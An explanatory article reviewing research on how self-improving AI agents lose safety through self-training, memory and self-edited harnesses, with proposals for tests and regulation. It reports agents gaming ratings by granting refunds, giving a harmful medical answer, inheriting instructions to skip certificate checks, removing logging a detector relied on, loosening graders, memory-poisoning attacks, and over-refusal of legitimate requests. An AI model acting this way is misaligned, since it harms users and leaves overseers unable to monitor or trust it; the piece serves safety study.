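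The team studied models whose weights were updated with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. All of them scored lower on safety tests after the training, even though the data they had generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a 200-step run with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Safety declined more in SEAgent, a system that operates a computer. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before and no longer avoided phishing sites.

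Memory can also cause a sudden failure. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A test at round 50 would not have detected the coming failure. With only ten queries per test, even a perfect score is compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 26 per cent.

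To see how common such shortcuts are, the team wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. None of the seven models tested did anything unsafe without the histories, but with them the models acted against the interests of users or their employer in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent recommended deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. The team wrote the histories to induce such behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real memories would do so.

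The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. This rate is high, but there was no comparison group of agents without an earlier tool, so it is unclear whether reuse made the agents less safe.

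Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the initial 99.4 per cent. A similar instruction in the workflow raised refusals from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent. Extra safety training after the weight updates raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its initial score.

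### Overcaution, inherited instructions and missing logs

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) surveys many other experiments, but usually reports only whether safety improved or worsened, not by how much. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B on harmless material and tested them with 330 prompts from 11 prohibited categories. After a single pass through the training data, the models complied with more of the harmful requests.

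A refusal rate alone can also mislead in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of a web-browsing agent fixed and varied the contents of its memory, over 106 steps. Memories of tasks it had carried out made unsafe actions more likely. Memories of refusals made them less likely, but the agent then refused legitimate requests too. An operator who measured only harmful actions could miss these unnecessary refusals, so each test of refusals needs a matching test of ordinary requests.

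Harmful changes can persist after their cause has gone. Roesner and Kohno (2026) worked with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits another agent's instructions and its own method of making edits. They planted tasks on websites with unverified security certificates. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. It survived further rounds of improvement on clean tasks because ignoring certificates did not lower the score there, and it disappeared only in a run that explicitly penalised the fault.

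An agent that can edit its own software may also disable the checks on it. In one experiment on invented tool results, a candidate version removed the logging that a hidden detector relied on but didn't fix the underlying fault. In another experiment, skills and the program that graded them changed together. After the researchers removed the grader's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything.

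These experiments are still short. The runs that Pu and colleagues list include 15 self-edits, 40 rounds of experience and 100 search iterations, units that have no common scale for length of service. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety lasts. To isolate the effect of such a revision, they recommend copying the system at the moment of change. One copy continues with the old method and the other uses the new one. Both get the same tasks and resources and take the same external tests.

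### Comparing different ways to learn

Memory, new instructions and new weights are hard to compare because researchers usually test each in its own way. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts eight methods through the same series of stages and scores each on forward transfer, described earlier, and on backward transfer. Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on a task from just after the model trained on it to the end of the last stage, averaged over all tasks except the last. A negative score means that later learning has damaged earlier abilities. Neither score depends on what changed inside the system, so both apply equally to a rewritten prompt and to new weights.

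The best method depended on the kind of change. GEPA rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score well. SDFT trains the weights on new data while pulling the model towards its previous version. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

| What changed between stages | Worked well | Worked badly |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | SDFT | GEPA |
| Facts on Wikipedia over several months | GRPO | SDFT |
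| Company reports, one year at a time | SDFT | GRPO and GEPA |

In the three-task test, GEPA gained almost 40 per cent on questions about finance and lost nearly all of it after the next task. SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks. But on Wikipedia, SDFT's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts there, but its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26, because its search scored only performance on the new facts. Refusals may disappear for the same reason when an agent's feedback measures only task success.

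A developer who tested learning methods on only one kind of change could therefore choose the wrong method for the product's real conditions. The study used one small model, Qwen3-8B, so its ranking may not hold for others. It also measured abilities, not safety. Adding a safety test to the table would be easy, and the useful summary would compare the safety score after every stage with the score at release. Backward transfer would be the wrong summary because no stage trains the model to refuse.

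### An average that hides a loss

The choice of summary matters in practice. Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters developed Thomson-1.0-Large by further training Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights anyone can download. They published scores from before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
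| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Average of the three safety and values measures | 71.4 | 83.6 |

The combined safety score rose by 12 points because political neutrality improved, although the other two parts of the score fell. The share of failures in adversarial testing grew from 4.1 to 6.6 per cent, and the overall average leaves that test out. Chen and colleagues say their method almost completely eliminates forgetting. That is fair for most of the abilities they measured, though coding also fell, from 43.9 to 39.9. The smaller Thomson model did better on safety. Its robustness improved from 48.7 to 56.3, and its adversarial score barely changed.

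Thomson did not learn in use. Its developers controlled the training data and could test the result before releasing it, both of which are harder with an agent that learns from whatever its users do. The published scores are still a useful example because readers can compare Thomson with the previous model on each measure separately.

### How much may each update lose?

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, try to turn such comparisons into a guarantee. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, memory, tools and workflow. Wei and colleagues keep the model fixed and let the harness H change. Let R_s(H) be the expected loss on the kind of tasks that the agent met in round s. If each later update u may raise that loss by at most ε_u, then after k rounds

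R_s(H_k) − R_s(H_s) ≤ ε_(s+1) + … + ε_k

The losses allowed at each update add up, as in bio-creep. To keep the total loss over 50 updates to 5 percentage points, a maker could allow each update to lose only 0.1 percentage points. Checking a limit that small with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 6 million test tasks per update, although a sharper test would need fewer if the old and new versions agreed on most tasks.

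Wei and colleagues also give a rule for accepting updates. In each of T rounds, the maker compares up to K candidates with the current version on m fresh tasks drawn from all the earlier rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true change in average loss is then never more than the measured change plus

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m)

The maker accepts a candidate only if this total is below zero. With five candidates in each of 50 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of error, the added term is 13 points when the maker uses 1,000 tasks. To detect an improvement of 5 points, the maker needs more than 6,800 fresh tasks each round.

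The rule protects only the average loss across earlier rounds. Suppose that one of ten earlier rounds tested refusals. If an update makes the agent fail 45 percentage points more often in that round but 6 points less often in each of the other nine, the average loss falls by 0.9 points and the rule accepts the update, given enough data. A developer who wants to preserve refusals has to set a separate limit on refusal failures.

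The proof also requires a fixed model, a fixed grader that the agent cannot alter, and test tasks that were not used to build the candidates. Wei and colleagues point out that an existing system, Self-Harness, reuses the same regression tests (checks that old behaviour still works) from round to round, so its tests are not as independent as the proof requires. Their analysis of how well updates generalise also assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect which tasks it receives. A service agent that became known for easy refunds would soon violate that assumption, because it would attract more refund requests.

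### Does a test before release still count?

Many rules for advanced AI rely on tests before release. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that these tests become less useful when a model gains abilities after release. Developers can add suitable safeguards only once they know what a model can do, and nobody can foresee every tool, data source or set of instructions that customers will combine with it. Learning in use would add to the problem, because malicious users could feed the model harmful data, or learning could accidentally undo its safety training.

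The Mint column adds that regulators use a model's size, or the computing power spent on training it, to judge what it can do. A small model that kept learning could become dangerous in one field while staying below every size or computing threshold.

Evidence from systems whose weights did not change supports much of this argument. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of four OpenAI models in a spreadsheet test, answered 30 per cent of the tasks correctly at first and 78 per cent after a program had improved its harness and instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 37 per cent without those improvements. Spreadsheets are not dangerous, but the result shows that an initial score may be a poor guide to what a model can do later. The refusal experiments show that safety can change just as much.

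Supporters of fixed weights can reasonably reply that changes are easier to inspect and correct when they are stored outside the weights. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose that a system should put new information into an external memory first, where people can correct or delete it. Weight updates should be rarer, and each should have to pass regression tests. Wei and colleagues note that people can read and compare instructions, notes and code directly, whereas finding out why two sets of weights behave differently may take further experiments.

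A reviewer can read a change and still miss the danger, as with AFlow's harmless-looking workflow. Pu and colleagues describe an attack called EvoBreak, which combines memories that each look harmless into a harmful result. Deleting a harmful memory may not remove its effects either. In an attack called SkillJack, the agent turned a poisoned memory into a separate skill, which could survive after the original record was gone. To undo such a change, an operator has to restore the agent's whole saved state, including the skills and instructions it has derived from its memories.

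Regression tests are the strongest part of the reply, but their design decides what they catch. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring how often two successive versions choose a different type of response to the same request:

D = P(type chosen by version t ≠ type chosen by version t + 1)

The types might be answering, declining, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. If harmful requests made up 1 per cent of the test set, SE-Agent's 45-point drop in refusals could change D by as little as 0.45 percentage points, so harmful requests need a separate count. Comparing only successive versions could also miss a slow decline like the one under Absolute-Zero. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D also does not change if the type of response stays the same and only its content gets worse. The medical agent that recommended deep breathing, for example, was still giving an answer.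 *RADE* is a proposal without experiments, so nobody has yet shown how well these checks would work together.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues for testing whole sequences of interactions and being able to stop an agent from saving anything further if risk builds up. This is also an argument rather than an experiment, but the results from the seven models support it. A release test without memory would have given all seven a perfect score. Adding past experiences revealed the danger and a difference between the models, with GPT-5 consistently the safest. Developers can run that kind of test before release by letting copies of an agent learn from simulated users and then repeating the safety tests. The simulation will not include every experience that real users provide, so the operator still has to repeat the tests in use. The refund agent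 went wrong within ten rounds, which suggests timing the tests by the number of new memories rather than by the calendar.

Goemans and colleagues would keep tests before release and add monitoring afterwards, along with rules for the companies that run models and for the systems and agents built on them. The Mint columnist would instead divide responsibility much as the law does for electricity, where the supplier's liability ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, and whoever then used the model would be strictly liable for harm. Strict liability would give users a strong reason to be careful, but the division depends on the safeguards surviving, and in Shao and colleagues' experiments safety declined during ordinary, harmless work. A law firm whose model became less safe in that way would be liable for a weakness it did not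 create and might be unable to detect.
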